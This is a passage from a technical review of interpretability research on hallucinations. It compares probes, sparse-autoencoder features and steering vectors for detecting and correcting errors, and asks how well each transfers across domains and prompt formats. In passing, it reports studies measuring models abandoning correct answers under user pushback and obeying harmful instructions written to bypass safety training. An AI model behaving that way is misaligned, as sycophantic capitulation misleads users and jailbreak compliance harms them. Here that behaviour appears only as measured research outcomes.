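Confidence beat the probe in every model with 410 million parameters or more, even though the probe's score is the best of five positions. (The paper's text gives gaps of 0.157 and 0.087 for the two largest models, but its table implies 0.101 and 0.081.) A better probe might have closed the gap, since Orgad and colleagues did much better on TriviaQA by reading the exact answer tokens. The probes' AUROCs were only around 0.7, so they are also a poor example of an excellent detector with no causal role.

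The probe's one advantage is that it works before the model writes anything, so it could block a doubtful answer or trigger a document search. At that point, position zero, its AUROC was 0.60–0.66 in the four models above 1 billion parameters. The paper also reports that detection is better there than four tokens later in some models. None of these differences survives Holm's correction for multiple tests, although the paper says one does. With seven tests, the smallest p-value must be below about 0.007, and it is 0.012.

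A fair baseline for a probe at position zero would be the entropy of the first answer token, which the model also computes before writing anything. Sadeghi and Becker compared the two on PopQA, a dataset of factual questions. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly or declined, and tested how well each measure separated those the model got right in at least one of five further attempts from those it never got right. The probe did better in all three models, so reading activations early can add information beyond first-token entropy.

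### What a steering vector can correct

The choice of direction probably doesn't explain the failure to correct answers. The researchers steered with a direction close to the mean difference, which usually works better for steering than a probe's own weights. But they changed only one layer and one position at a time, and five of their seven models answered no more than a third of the questions correctly.

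Their standard of success is a more basic problem. Steering along a direction that represents "I do not know" may make the model more or less willing to answer, but it cannot supply a fact the model never learned.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, show why even a known fact may be hard to bring out. For a small push $v$, the change in the total probability of a chosen set of tokens is approximately

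$$\sigma_p(Jv)\;\sigma_p(r)\;\mathrm{Corr}_p(r,Jv),$$

where $J$ converts a change in activations into changes in the output logits, $r$ is 1 for the chosen tokens and 0 for all others, and the subscript $p$ means that tokens are weighted by their current probability. The first factor measures how strongly the push affects the output, and the last measures whether it favours the chosen tokens. The middle factor equals $\sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)}$, where $\pi$ is the probability those tokens already have. With the other factors equal, a push therefore raises the right answer's probability about 46 times less if it starts at 0.01% than if it starts at 30%. Across four models and 50 concepts, pushes that kept the text fluent gave about 94.5% of the added probability to the 2.5% of tokens that were already most likely.

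A fairer test of an "I do not know" signal is whether it makes the model decline questions it would get wrong. Sadeghi and Becker ran this test on PopQA, steering towards "unknown" along the mean difference. They called an error uncertain if the model repeated it in at most two of five samples and never gave the right answer, and confident if it repeated the error in at least four. The table shows the changes in percentage points:

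| Change after steering | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors that became refusals | +44 | +30 | +18 |
| The same, with a random direction | +7 | +9 | +1 |
| Confident errors that became refusals | +5 | +4 | +2 |
| Correct answers that became refusals | +7 | +3 | +1 |

The direction clearly affects errors, but judged by corrections alone it would seem almost useless. Among errors for which the model had given the right answer in another sample, steering along it corrected 11%, 3% and 3%, while steering along a random direction corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. Detection and control were also both weaker on confident errors. The probe flagged these 21 to 32 points less often than uncertain errors, and steering prevented mainly uncertain errors.

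The random corrections also make the earlier result look odd. The accuracies in *Detection Without Correction* imply about 2,400 wrong answers. Each was steered at six strengths, so at least a few should have become right by chance. The paper reports no direction that changed answers in its setup, so a fault in the intervention or the scoring remains possible.

### Inference-Time Intervention

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, made models more truthful by steering them. They trained a probe on every attention head of LLaMA-7B to separate true from false answers in TruthfulQA. They then selected the heads with the most accurate probes, 48 in their preferred setting, and steered each head's output towards true answers at every generated token.

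Their main score multiplies the share of answers rated true by the share rated informative, which stops a model from doing well by always replying "I have no comment". The intervention raised this score from 30.5% to 43.5% in LLaMA-7B and from 32.5% to 65.1% in Alpaca, a version trained to follow instructions. Alpaca's answers remained about 98% informative, so evasive replies do not explain its gain. For LLaMA-7B, however, putting example answers in the prompt worked better, at 49.5%. Huang also notes that the intervention made the model worse at predicting ordinary web text.

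Several differences may explain why this worked when steering on TriviaQA did not. Li and colleagues intervened in many places and at every token. They also targeted errors where the model in some sense has the right answer but gives a popular misconception instead, so the right answer may have started with a higher probability. Finally, TruthfulQA accepts many different true replies, whereas a trivia question usually needs one particular name.

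Probes were more useful for choosing where to intervene than for choosing which direction to use. In a separate comparison, the score was 30.5% without steering, 31.2% with random directions, 34.8% with the probes' own weights and 42.3% with mean differences. With mean differences, shifting every head instead of only those with accurate probes reduced the score to 35.4%. These results support separating detection from control when choosing a direction, but much less when choosing a location.

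The effect also transferred to other datasets without retuning. Multiple-choice accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU. Li and colleagues did not report how well the probes detected errors on those datasets, so the results do not show whether detection transferred too.

### Choosing features for detection or for steering

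*AxBench* compares the two uses on a larger scale, but for general concepts rather than errors. For each of 500 concepts at each of four sites in two Gemma 2 models, the researchers fitted the supervised methods on 144 examples. They measured how well each method detected the concept in new text. They also steered the model's replies to ordinary instructions, and a language model gave each reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero.

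| Method | Detection AUROC | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature labelled with the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both uses | 0.938 | 0.543 |

The two sparse-autoencoder rows are the most informative comparison because they differ only in how the feature was chosen. Choosing it by detection raised AUROC by 0.22 and slightly lowered the steering score. But the last row shows that a single direction can work well for both detection and steering if researchers train it for both.

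*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) offers an explanation. It lists the 20 tokens that a feature would promote if it acted directly on the output. A feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. Its output score measures how much amplifying the feature raises the probability and rank of a listed token after a neutral prompt. In samples of 100 features per layer from two Gemma 2 models, few features scored highly on both. High input scores were typical of the first half of the network, and high output scores were typical of the last third.

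On the *AxBench* concepts, keeping only features with high output scores raised the steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another. These gains are smaller than the two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues emphasise, which they get by comparing their results with the lower scores in the original benchmark.

The input score is also an imperfect measure of detection. A late feature may become active just before the model writes "hair", and so detect that the word is coming, even though its input score is zero. The study is therefore better evidence about how to choose features for steering than about which features are poor detectors. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise reports that choosing the features most correlated with a behaviour is suboptimal for steering. But it finds that features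 pointing in nearly the same direction as a probe tend to steer about equally well, so a probe may still help locate useful features.

### Strong detectors with weak effects

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) give the clearest example of an error signal that detects errors without controlling them. They asked a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model about real entities and invented ones, such as a country called Norlandia. A probe separated the two perfectly from layer 5 onwards, yet steering along the difference between their mean activations made the model invent more answers. A direction computed from the output weights of words that begin refusals steered the model better but detected invented entities only weakly. A single direction did both detect and control a different behaviour, whether the model wraps its output in code formatting.

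Perfect detection is less impressive here because many of the invented names look invented. Many directions can also detect the same difference. Galeone and colleagues built two excellent detectors that were nearly perpendicular to each other, so if intervening on one direction fails to change the model's behavior, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use unfamiliarity.

Ferrando and colleagues found that their unknown-entity feature raised refusals to almost 100%. In the same model, Galeone and colleagues amplified a feature with a similar role by up to 50 times and saw no change in refusals. The feature Galeone and colleagues used came from layer 22 of 26, whereas the best features in Ferrando and colleagues' work were in the middle layers. A signal may influence the decision to answer at one layer and still be readable in later layers, after that decision is made.

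Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, searched many more locations. They trained a 3-million-parameter transformer to combine six numbers into a target and to write out its search, including backtracking from dead ends. Probes predicted whether the final answer would be correct, with an AUROC that reached about 0.94 late in the search. They steered with probe weights, mean differences and vectors optimised directly to produce correct answers, at different positions and in different components, but no direction consistently improved the results.

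This is stronger evidence than the TriviaQA null result because the search was so broad, although the model is tiny. The problem of the missing fact remains, because a fixed vector might prompt the model to backtrack but cannot specify which calculation will reach a particular target.

### Evidence that would count against this view

Some results suggest a closer link between detection and control. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, looked for a direction that predicts when a model will abandon a correct trivia answer because the user objects. In Qwen2.5-7B, the direction had an AUROC of 0.778, and ablating it reduced these reversals by 4.8 percentage points. Ablation had no clear effect in Llama-3.1-8B (AUROC 0.710) or Qwen2.5-1.5B (AUROC below 0.70).

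Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that probe quality predicts causal relevance, but three models are too few to establish this. The confidence interval for the smallest model, from a reduction of 5.9 points to an increase of 2.1, includes the effect found in Qwen2.5-7B. Their result is also less useful to the law firm than the converse would be, because the firm wants to know whether a causal effect predicts good detection.

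Shafran and Geva show that the conflict between using probes for detection and using them for steering can be mild. Restricting probes to the directions that most affect the model's output improved median steering scores by 17–118%, depending on the model, while median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. They did not test whether the restricted probes transferred better to new domains.

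Evidence that intervention effects predict detection on new data would refute the separation view. Researchers could collect many signals with similar AUROCs on trivia, measure how much ablating each one changes trivia errors compared with a matched control, and compute its AUROC on legal questions without refitting. If the view is correct, signals with larger effects should detect legal errors no better than the others. Detecting a correlation of 0.5 with 80% power would take about 29 independent signals, and more if many of them overlap.

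The closest existing evidence, Huang and colleagues' comparison of probe locations, counts somewhat against the view. On altered prompts, probes that read causally identified activations outperformed probes that read activations outside the mechanism. However, their lead was even larger on the original prompts, so an ordinary detection test would have ranked them higher without any intervention.

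## Whether intervention-tested signals carry over to new domains and error types

H-neurons are the best-studied case, because three research teams have both used them to detect errors on new data and altered them while a model was running. The teams disagree about how well detection and the effects of altering the neurons transfer. Much of the disagreement arises because they chose different tasks and measured different outcomes.

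### Neurons that predict hallucinations

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They asked each model TriviaQA questions ten times each and kept 1,000 that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly. They excluded questions that the model declined to answer, so every wrong example was an attempt at an answer.

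At each token $t$ of the answer itself, they measured how much of an MLP's output came from each neuron:

$$\mathrm{CETT}_{j,t}=\frac{|z_{j,t}|\,\|w_j\|}{\|o_t\|}.$$

Here $z_{j,t}$ is the activation of neuron $j$, $w_j$ is the vector the neuron adds to the output per unit of activation, and $o_t$ is the MLP's whole output. If a neuron's activation is 2, its vector has length 0.5, and the MLP's output has length 10, the neuron contributes 0.1.

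They averaged these contributions over the answer's tokens and fitted a logistic regression to predict hallucination, with the same penalty on absolute weights that Azizian and colleagues used. They used tokens outside the answer as extra negative examples so the classifier would not select neurons that are active throughout a response. The neurons with positive weights are the H-neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier used about ten of roughly 459,000 neurons.

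Gao and colleagues then tested the classifiers on single answers to new questions. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Questions | H-neurons, average of six models | Random neurons, average of six models | H-neurons, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 78.8 | 62.4 | 70.1 |
| NQ-Open (web questions) | 68.8 | 57.2 | 63.3 |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 71.4 | 58.3 | 66.0 |
| Invented entities | 80.9 | 62.3 | 43.1 |

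The classifiers clearly transferred to NQ-Open and BioASQ, where guessing gives 50%. Their high average on questions about invented entities, such as a medicine that does not exist, is harder to interpret because any confident answer is a hallucination, so a detector may only need to distinguish answers from refusals. In Mistral-7B, even a classifier using random neurons reached 80.9% on these questions.

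Llama-3.1-8B is the exception, as its H-neurons reached only 43.1% on invented entities, compared with 50.6% for random neurons. Gao and colleagues had fitted the threshold to trivia, so the low result may reflect a shift in all the scores rather than a reversed signal.

### Scaling H-neurons up and down

To find out whether H-neurons influence behaviour, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by factors from 0 to 3. They suspected that these neurons make a model too eager to satisfy its user, a tendency they call over-compliance, and that inventing an answer is one symptom of it. They therefore measured how often the model:

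- answered a question that rested on a false premise
- adopted false information from the prompt
- gave up a correct answer when the user doubted it
- obeyed a harmful instruction written to get past its safety training.

Compliance generally rose with the scaling factor, by an average of about 3.0 percentage points per unit in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. But in Gemma-3-4B, for example, compliance with doubtful users rose at first and then fell as the factor increased.

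Neurons selected on trivia affected four quite different tasks, which is some evidence of intervention transfer. This does not show that H-neurons cause ordinary factual errors, because none of the four outcomes is an error rate on ordinary questions. Gao and colleagues also do not report scaling random neurons for comparison, so the result falls short of causal validation. One of the outcomes is not clearly a fault, since a law firm that supplies its own documents wants the model to adopt what is in them.

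The method for selecting H-neurons also limits how much suppressing them could affect trivia errors. It tunes the penalty to maximise the sum of the classifier's accuracy and the model's TriviaQA performance with the H-neurons suppressed. This protects the model's general abilities, but it favours neurons that can be suppressed without lowering TriviaQA performance.

### Transfer to law, finance and code

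Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested more distant domains. They fitted a separate classifier for each of six domains in each of five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Only the general-knowledge questions, from TriviaQA, were open-ended. For law, the model chose a court's holding from five options, and for science it chose from four answers to a school question. For finance, it labeled a text's sentiment as one of three classes. The last two tasks were yes-or-no judgments of whether an act is morally wrong and whether a piece of code has a security flaw.

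The table shows AUROC averaged over the five models:

| Trained on | General | Legal | Financial | Science | Moral | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.861 | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
| Legal | 0.525 | 0.796 | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Financial | 0.526 | 0.595 | 0.811 | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| Science | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | 0.802 | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Moral | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | 0.846 | 0.530 |
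| Code | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | 0.585 |

Classifiers averaged 0.783 in their own domain and 0.563 in the others, and the gap was at least 0.16 in every model. In a case close to the law firm's, the trivia classifier scored only 0.58 on legal questions, compared with 0.80 for a classifier trained on them.

The averages are more reliable than the individual scores. Some test sets had as few as 26 answers, and Vaddi and Vaddi give two estimates for Llama-3.1-8B on financial sentiment, 0.890 and 0.662, from different analyses of the same task.

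Some classifiers' predictions were reversed in a new domain. The code classifier scored 0.210 on moral questions in Nemotron-4B, and the legal classifier scored 0.256 on them in Phi-3.5-mini. With 66 and 192 test answers, respectively, scores this low are unlikely to be due to chance. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that neurons that predict errors in one domain predict correct answers in another. But the legal classifier scored 0.779 on the same moral questions in Nemotron-4B and 0.747 in Qwen2.5-3B, so the reversal from legal to moral questions does not hold across models.

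A simpler explanation is that some classifiers detect which answer the model is about to give. Suppose that 20 of 100 acts are wrong and a model condemns 60 of them, including all 20. All 40 of its errors are then condemnations, as are 20 of its 60 correct answers. A classifier that detects only whether the model condemns the act would have an AUROC of 0.83. On another task, the same neurons might be active when the model gives an answer that it gives too rarely, and the classifier could then score as low as 0.17. Vaddi and Vaddi could check this by comparing each classifier with a baseline that uses only the model's chosen answer.

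Answer format may also explain their best transfers, which were between law and science. They suggest that these transfers worked because both domains depend on structured reasoning, but law and science were also the only two multiple-choice tasks. Moral judgement and code did not transfer to each other even though both use a binary format. However, the code classifier was barely better than guessing on code itself, so it had little signal to transfer.

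Vaddi and Vaddi scaled the H-neurons in three models, using 200 questions per domain. Setting them to zero raised the error rate by 0.19 percentage points in the domain that the neurons came from and by 0.01 points in other domains. Tripling them had similarly small effects, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Because scaling had no significant effect even in the original domain, the experiment cannot show whether an effect would transfer, and it does not support their warning that suppressing the wrong domain's neurons could increase hallucination.

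### Transfer without shared neurons

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, stayed closer to the original setting. They repeated the procedure on TriviaQA, NQ-Open and BioASQ with Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it, MedGemma 4B. In Gemma, all six transfers between datasets were above chance. The AUROCs were:

| Trained on | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ |
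|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.811 | 0.721 | 0.868 |
| NQ-Open | 0.684 | 0.702 | 0.809 |
| BioASQ | 0.626 | 0.646 | 0.969 |

The scores on BioASQ are surprisingly high, given that biology was one of the isolated tasks in Azizian and colleagues' experiments, possibly because Cavus and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers. If Gemma often declined biomedical questions, a classifier could score well by detecting refusals, which are easier to spot than false answers.

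The NQ-Open classifier's ranking of answers also transferred better than its threshold. On BioASQ, its AUROC was 0.809, but its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right and on wrong answers) was only 0.540, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. A law firm in this position would have a useful ranking, but would need to reset the threshold on labelled legal answers before using it to flag errors.

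The classifiers transferred even though they used mostly different neurons. The TriviaQA and BioASQ classifiers shared four H-neurons, those for TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and those for NQ-Open and BioASQ shared none. Cavus and colleagues attribute the small overlap to the penalty on absolute weights, which selects somewhat arbitrarily among correlated neurons. In Gemma, 19 of the 22 H-neurons had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron that the classifier had not selected. When they refitted the classifiers with a penalty on squared weights, at most a quarter of the original H-neurons remained among the top-ranked neurons.

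A selected neuron is therefore often one of several nearly equivalent neurons. This weakens Vaddi and Vaddi's claim that each domain has its own population of hallucination neurons, but not their finding that classifiers transfer poorly. It may also be why zeroing the neurons had no effect, since the model could still use the correlated neurons that remained.

When Cavus and colleagues suppressed H-neurons in Gemma, its accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 49.6% to 47.2%. If these neurons cause errors, accuracy should have risen. Suppressing random neurons from the same layers gave 48.2%, so only 1.0 point of the 2.4-point fall is specific to the H-neurons. Cavus and colleagues tested the significance of the fall against the unmodified model, not this control. In MedGemma, suppressing H-neurons lowered accuracy on BioASQ from 48.6% to 47.7%, whereas suppressing random neurons raised it to 50.4%.

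Cavus and colleagues nonetheless interpret these results as confirming that H-neurons have causal control. That is defensible only in the sense that changing the neurons affects accuracy. Doubling their activations also lowered accuracy in both models, as we would expect if any disturbance to them does slight damage, and Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that they did not rule out a general loss of ability. They also suppressed every neuron with a non-zero weight, whereas Gao and colleagues used only those with positive weights. Neurons with negative weights are more active on right answers, so suppressing them might well cause errors.

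### Why the three studies disagree

The detection results are easier to reconcile than the intervention results because the teams tested different kinds of transfer. Gao and colleagues and Cavus and colleagues moved classifiers between sets of short factual questions, and the classifiers kept much of their accuracy. They lost most of it when Vaddi and Vaddi moved them between tasks that differ in subject, skill and answer format. The move from general trivia to biomedicine shows that classifiers can still work after a change of subject when the short-answer format stays the same. But none of the three teams tested open-ended legal questions, so their results cannot show whether the trivia classifier failed on law because of the subject or the multiple-choice format.

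The teams also measured the neurons differently. Vaddi and Vaddi describe their method as the same as Gao and colleagues', but their formula is

$$\mathrm{CETT}_j=a_j\,\|w_j\|,$$

where $a_j$ is the neuron's activation. It keeps the activation's sign and does not divide by the size of the MLP's output. In the earlier example, the neuron's contribution would be 1 instead of 0.1. If a longer prompt doubled every activation in the layer, this value would double while the original measure stayed the same. Variation of this kind between questions adds noise to the scores. Vaddi and Vaddi also do not say that they restricted the measurement to answer tokens, which had greatly improved Orgad and colleagues' probes. Their classifiers did well within most domains, so the formula is unlikely to explain the whole gap, but it may have made transfer worse.

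The choice of outcome measure probably matters most in intervention tests. If H-neurons make a model more willing to answer, suppressing them should make it decline more questions. But suppression would have little effect on multiple-choice or binary tasks, where the model has to pick an answer, and five of Vaddi and Vaddi's six tasks have one of these formats.

The same hypothesis could explain the fall in accuracy that Cavus and colleagues found. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right. After suppression, it declines 10 of the questions it had got wrong and 2 that it had got right. If refusals count as wrong, its accuracy falls from 50% to 48%, although it gives 40 false answers instead of 50. Cavus and colleagues report only accuracy, which could fall by the same amount if suppression slightly damaged the model. Separate counts of right, wrong and declined answers would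 show which had happened.

So far, H-neurons have been shown only to correlate with factual errors, though there is suggestive evidence that they causally affect compliance. They detect errors fairly well on new sets of short factual questions and poorly on more distant tasks. Their value is uncertain even on the short questions, because none of the three teams compared them with output confidence. They therefore offer little support for the idea that a signal that passes an intervention test will detect errors more widely.

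### Steering along general and specific directions

H-neuron research compares one set of neurons across domains. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* describes an experiment that instead compares broad and narrow signals on the same questions. The researchers used Llama-3.1-8B and 1,024 factual questions from a verified version of SimpleQA. They paired each correct answer $a^+$ with a wrong answer $a^-$ of the same type, so that a person's name was matched with another person's name, and measured

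$$\log P(a^+\mid q)-\log P(a^-\mid q)$$

before and after steering at layer 15. They obtained the directions with Stratified INLP, the procedure that separates general from domain-specific directions. Fourteen were specific and one was general.

The specific directions raised the difference by 0.05 on average. The general direction, which was meant to detect falsehood most widely, lowered it by 0.07, so it did not steer the model well.

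These effects are small. If the model gave the right answer 60% of the combined probability of the two answers, an increase of 0.05 would raise that share to 61.2%, and a decrease of 0.07 would lower it to 58.3%. Most of the change also occurred on questions where the model already favoured the right answer. On the tenth of questions where it did so most strongly, the specific directions added about 0.10 and the general direction subtracted about 0.11. Steering had very little effect where the model initially favoured the wrong answer. The specific directions thus made the model more confident of facts it knew, and the researchers acknowledge that steering did not reliably change its answers.

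The specific directions that worked mainly lowered the probability of the wrong answer. The general direction raised the probability of both answers, but raised the wrong one's more. The researchers suggest that it mixes factual truth with sycophancy, since its training data included sycophantic lies and the direction specific to those lies did even more harm. If so, the result may depend heavily on the test. SimpleQA contains only factual questions, which suits directions from factual datasets. The general direction might do better on a test in which users pressure the model.

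The experiment has other limits. The researchers report no comparison with random directions of the same length, which is a serious omission when the effects are this small. The wrong answers came from other questions and were not the model's own mistakes. The main evidence that the general directions detect falsehood widely comes from a 70-billion-parameter model, but the steering experiment used one with 8 billion. *Detection Without Correction* describes this as a common problem, since most work reports detection and correction separately, often on different models.

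The result is still a reason not to infer how well a direction detects errors in new data from its effect on answers there, or the reverse. Most of the specific directions were poor detectors outside their own domain, yet most had a positive effect on SimpleQA, which was not used to fit them. A direction may therefore influence answers in a new dataset without detecting errors well there, although the researchers did not measure how well these directions detect errors on SimpleQA.

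### Two types of error in vision-language models

A signal may also have to carry over between types of error within a single task. Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations*, tested this in three models that process images and text. They showed volunteers images with short descriptions, some of which contained one wrong word, and gave them 15 seconds to find it. An error counted as obvious if at least four of five volunteers found it (for example, calling an overcast sky "cloudless"). It counted as elusive if no more than two did, or if three did but the group was slow (for example, misidentifying the material of a boat).

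For each type, they computed the difference between the models' average activations on faulty and accurate descriptions. They then ablated that direction throughout the network while the model judged whether a description matched its image. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the probability that the model gave to the wrong verdict:

| Model | Direction ablated | Obvious errors | Elusive errors |
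|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Obvious | −32.1 | −25.0 |
| | Elusive | −19.6 | −16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Obvious | −8.1 | −4.8 |
| | Elusive | −17.4 | −15.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | Obvious | −35.3 | −26.6 |
| | Elusive | −17.5 | −19.4 |

Each direction substantially affected the other type of error. In every model, one of the two directions worked better on both types: the obvious direction in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and LLaVA, and the elusive direction in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. This does not fit well with Pang and colleagues' claim that interventions are more effective on the type they target.

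This comparison is not entirely fair, however, because Pang and colleagues chose the strength of each ablation separately. The ratio of a direction's effect on elusive errors to its effect on obvious ones is less sensitive to strength. For the obvious direction, this ratio was 59% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 78% in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 75% in LLaVA. For the elusive direction, it was 87%, 85% and 111%, respectively. The elusive direction therefore acted relatively more on elusive errors in all three models, but most of each direction's effect was common to both types. The two directions also became more similar in deeper layers.

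Some of this common effect may not be a correction of errors. When the obvious direction was ablated in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 26 points of the 32-point reduction went to the verdict "Uncertain" and 6 to the right verdict. In LLaVA, nearly all of the reduction went to the right verdict. The right verdict is "No" for every faulty description, so an ablation that just made a model say "No" more often would also reduce both types of error. Pang and colleagues guarded against this by choosing directions that changed the model's behaviour on accurate descriptions as little as possible, and scores on two general benchmarks fell by no more than 2.2 points.

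The experiment is reasonable evidence that interventions can transfer between types of error when the task and format stay the same. It does not show that the directions would detect both types, because Pang and colleagues selected the directions for their effect when ablated and did not report their AUROCs.

### A test that compares signals on equal terms

No published study appears to rank error signals by their intervention effects and then compare how well they detect errors in new domains. *CausalGaze* (2026), one of the few that come close, describes a detector built with counterfactual interventions on a graph of a model's internal activity. When the researchers trained it on one dataset and tested it on others, its average F1 score was 3.6% higher than that of HaluGNN, another graph-based detector. But the two detectors may differ in other ways, so the gain may not come from the interventions.

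Huang and colleagues come closest to providing a ranking. For many candidate sites in the network, they measured how reliably copying activations from one prompt to another changed the answer as predicted, and how well each site predicted whether the model was right. On the original prompts, sites with stronger causal effects generally had higher AUROCs, though further gains made no difference near the causal measure's maximum. This supports the causal view, but a ranking on the original prompts does not show which sites would transfer best.

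Another of their detectors is more relevant to transfer. It uses a classifier trained, without any wrong answers, to read the intermediate result that the model has computed, and it treats a low-confidence reading as a sign of error. Its average AUROC fell only from 0.77 on the original prompts to 0.75 on the altered ones. A probe trained on right and wrong answers at the same sites fell from 0.90 to 0.78, which was still slightly better. This suggests that training on errors can add useful but fragile cues even when a detector reads a causal site.

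*Decodability is Not Causality* offers a way to build the ranking by ablating sets of sparse-autoencoder features. Ablating features that mattered to both the truth probe and the model's output flipped that output on 13–27% of statements, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features. When the researchers ranked the features on one half of the data and ablated them on the other, the rates were 12%, 8.5% and 1%, respectively, which narrowed the gap between the first two groups. They did not test which features detect falsehood better in a new setting.

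Their results also show that counting changed answers is not enough to establish that a feature causes errors. In a sample of 800 statements, 86 of the 90 flips were from "True" to "False", and the model did not become more accurate. These features controlled its output but did not specifically cause its errors.

A fair comparison could combine these methods as follows:

1. Collect open-ended questions on trivia, law, medicine and arithmetic, all in the same format, and allow the model to decline. Mark its own answers as right, wrong or declined.
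2. Find candidate signals on one part of the trivia data. Treat groups of highly correlated neurons or features as a single signal, so that ablating one member does not leave its near-equivalents in place.
3. Keep only signals with similar AUROCs on trivia, for example between 0.65 and 0.70. Otherwise, signals with stronger effects might transfer better simply because they were better detectors to begin with.
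4. On a second part of the trivia data, ablate and amplify each signal. Measure the change in the error rate among answered questions, and subtract the change produced by random signals that disturb neutral text equally.
5. Without refitting anything, compute each signal's AUROC in the other domains and how much it adds to output confidence, and test whether signals with larger effects on trivia errors do better.

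The fourth step needs far more questions than most of these studies used, because the effects are small. Suppose that ablating a signal switches 4% of answers between right and wrong. With $n$ questions, the standard error of the net change is about $\sqrt{0.04/n}$, which is 1 percentage point for 400 questions. If the true effects also have a standard deviation of 1 point across signals, half of the variance in the measured effects will be noise. A true correlation of 0.5 between effect and transfer would then appear as about 0.35, and researchers would need about 61 independent signals to detect it with 80% power, compared with 29 if they could measure the effects perfectly. With 3,600 questions, they would need about 33 signals.

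The choice of legal questions matters as much as the number of signals. The theory behind causal validation predicts better transfer only where the cause of error stays the same. Researchers should therefore test both questions that depend on obscure case names, where errors might have the same cause as in trivia, and questions about well-known cases that require several steps of inference. If signals with large effects on trivia detect errors better than other signals only in the first set, the causal view is right where its theory applies, and the law firm would need to know which kind of question its lawyers ask. If they do no better than other signals in either set, the firm can ignore intervention results when it chooses a detector.

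## Whether error signals survive a change of prompt format

Moving a detector from trivia to legal questions usually changes the prompt's format as well as its subject, and either change could make the detector fail. Researchers can separate the two by keeping the same questions and changing only the format. On the causal view, if the new format does not change the causes of error, a signal that causes errors should still predict them, and intervening on it should have the same effect.

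### A web agent that names missing elements

*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* describes the most direct test of this prediction. The researchers used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a web agent, which carries out tasks on live websites one action at a time. At each step, the prompt listed the available actions in JSON, a data format with labelled fields, and the model had to choose one. Of the 2,071 actions it took in 300 episodes, 32.6% were hallucinations, meaning that the model tried to use an element that was not on the list, such as a search box that the page did not have.

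The researchers trained linear probes to predict these hallucinations at the end of the prompt, at the start of the field that identifies the chosen element, and at the start of the identifier. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.80 at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and the signal was stronger at the two later points. At the start of the field, the signal was already strong in the lowest layer, so the probe may partly have detected a surface cue, such as the type of action the model had just written.

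They then steered along the probes' own weights, away from hallucination. The best direction, from layer 17 at the start of the field, made 85.4% of hallucinated actions valid but also made 7.0% of valid actions hallucinated. The direction with the AUROC of 0.80 corrected only 41.5% of hallucinated actions and made 10.8% of valid ones hallucinated. Directions from the start of the identifier corrected at most 46.3%, although the error signal was strong there in every layer. The model may already have selected an element by that point.

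Steering worked much better here than in the trivia experiments, probably because the model only had to copy an identifier from the prompt. The researchers don't report a comparison with random directions, but steering in a random direction is unlikely to make a model copy a valid identifier. However, an action counted as "fixed" if it was on the list, so it may not have helped with the task.

### From JSON to a numbered list

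The researchers then ran the same 300 tasks with the actions in a numbered markdown list, and asked the model to reply in that style too. They kept the identifiers unchanged and reused the layer-17 direction without refitting it:

| Steering strength | JSON: fixed | JSON: broken | Numbered list: fixed | Numbered list: broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.9% | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0.0% |
| 20 | 75.6% | 3.1% | 41.9% | 2.3% |
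| 40 | 85.4% | 7.0% | 58.1% | 7.0% |

Detection also became substantially worse. The researchers conclude that the direction mixes information about hallucination with information about the format. The steering results fit this explanation. With the numbered list, a strength of 20 fixed about as many errors as a strength of 10 had with JSON, as if half of the steering affected something that mattered only in JSON.

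The size of the drop is uncertain. The percentages in the last row match 35 fixed actions out of 41 with JSON and 18 out of 31 with the list. If those are the counts, the 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about 7 to 48 percentage points.

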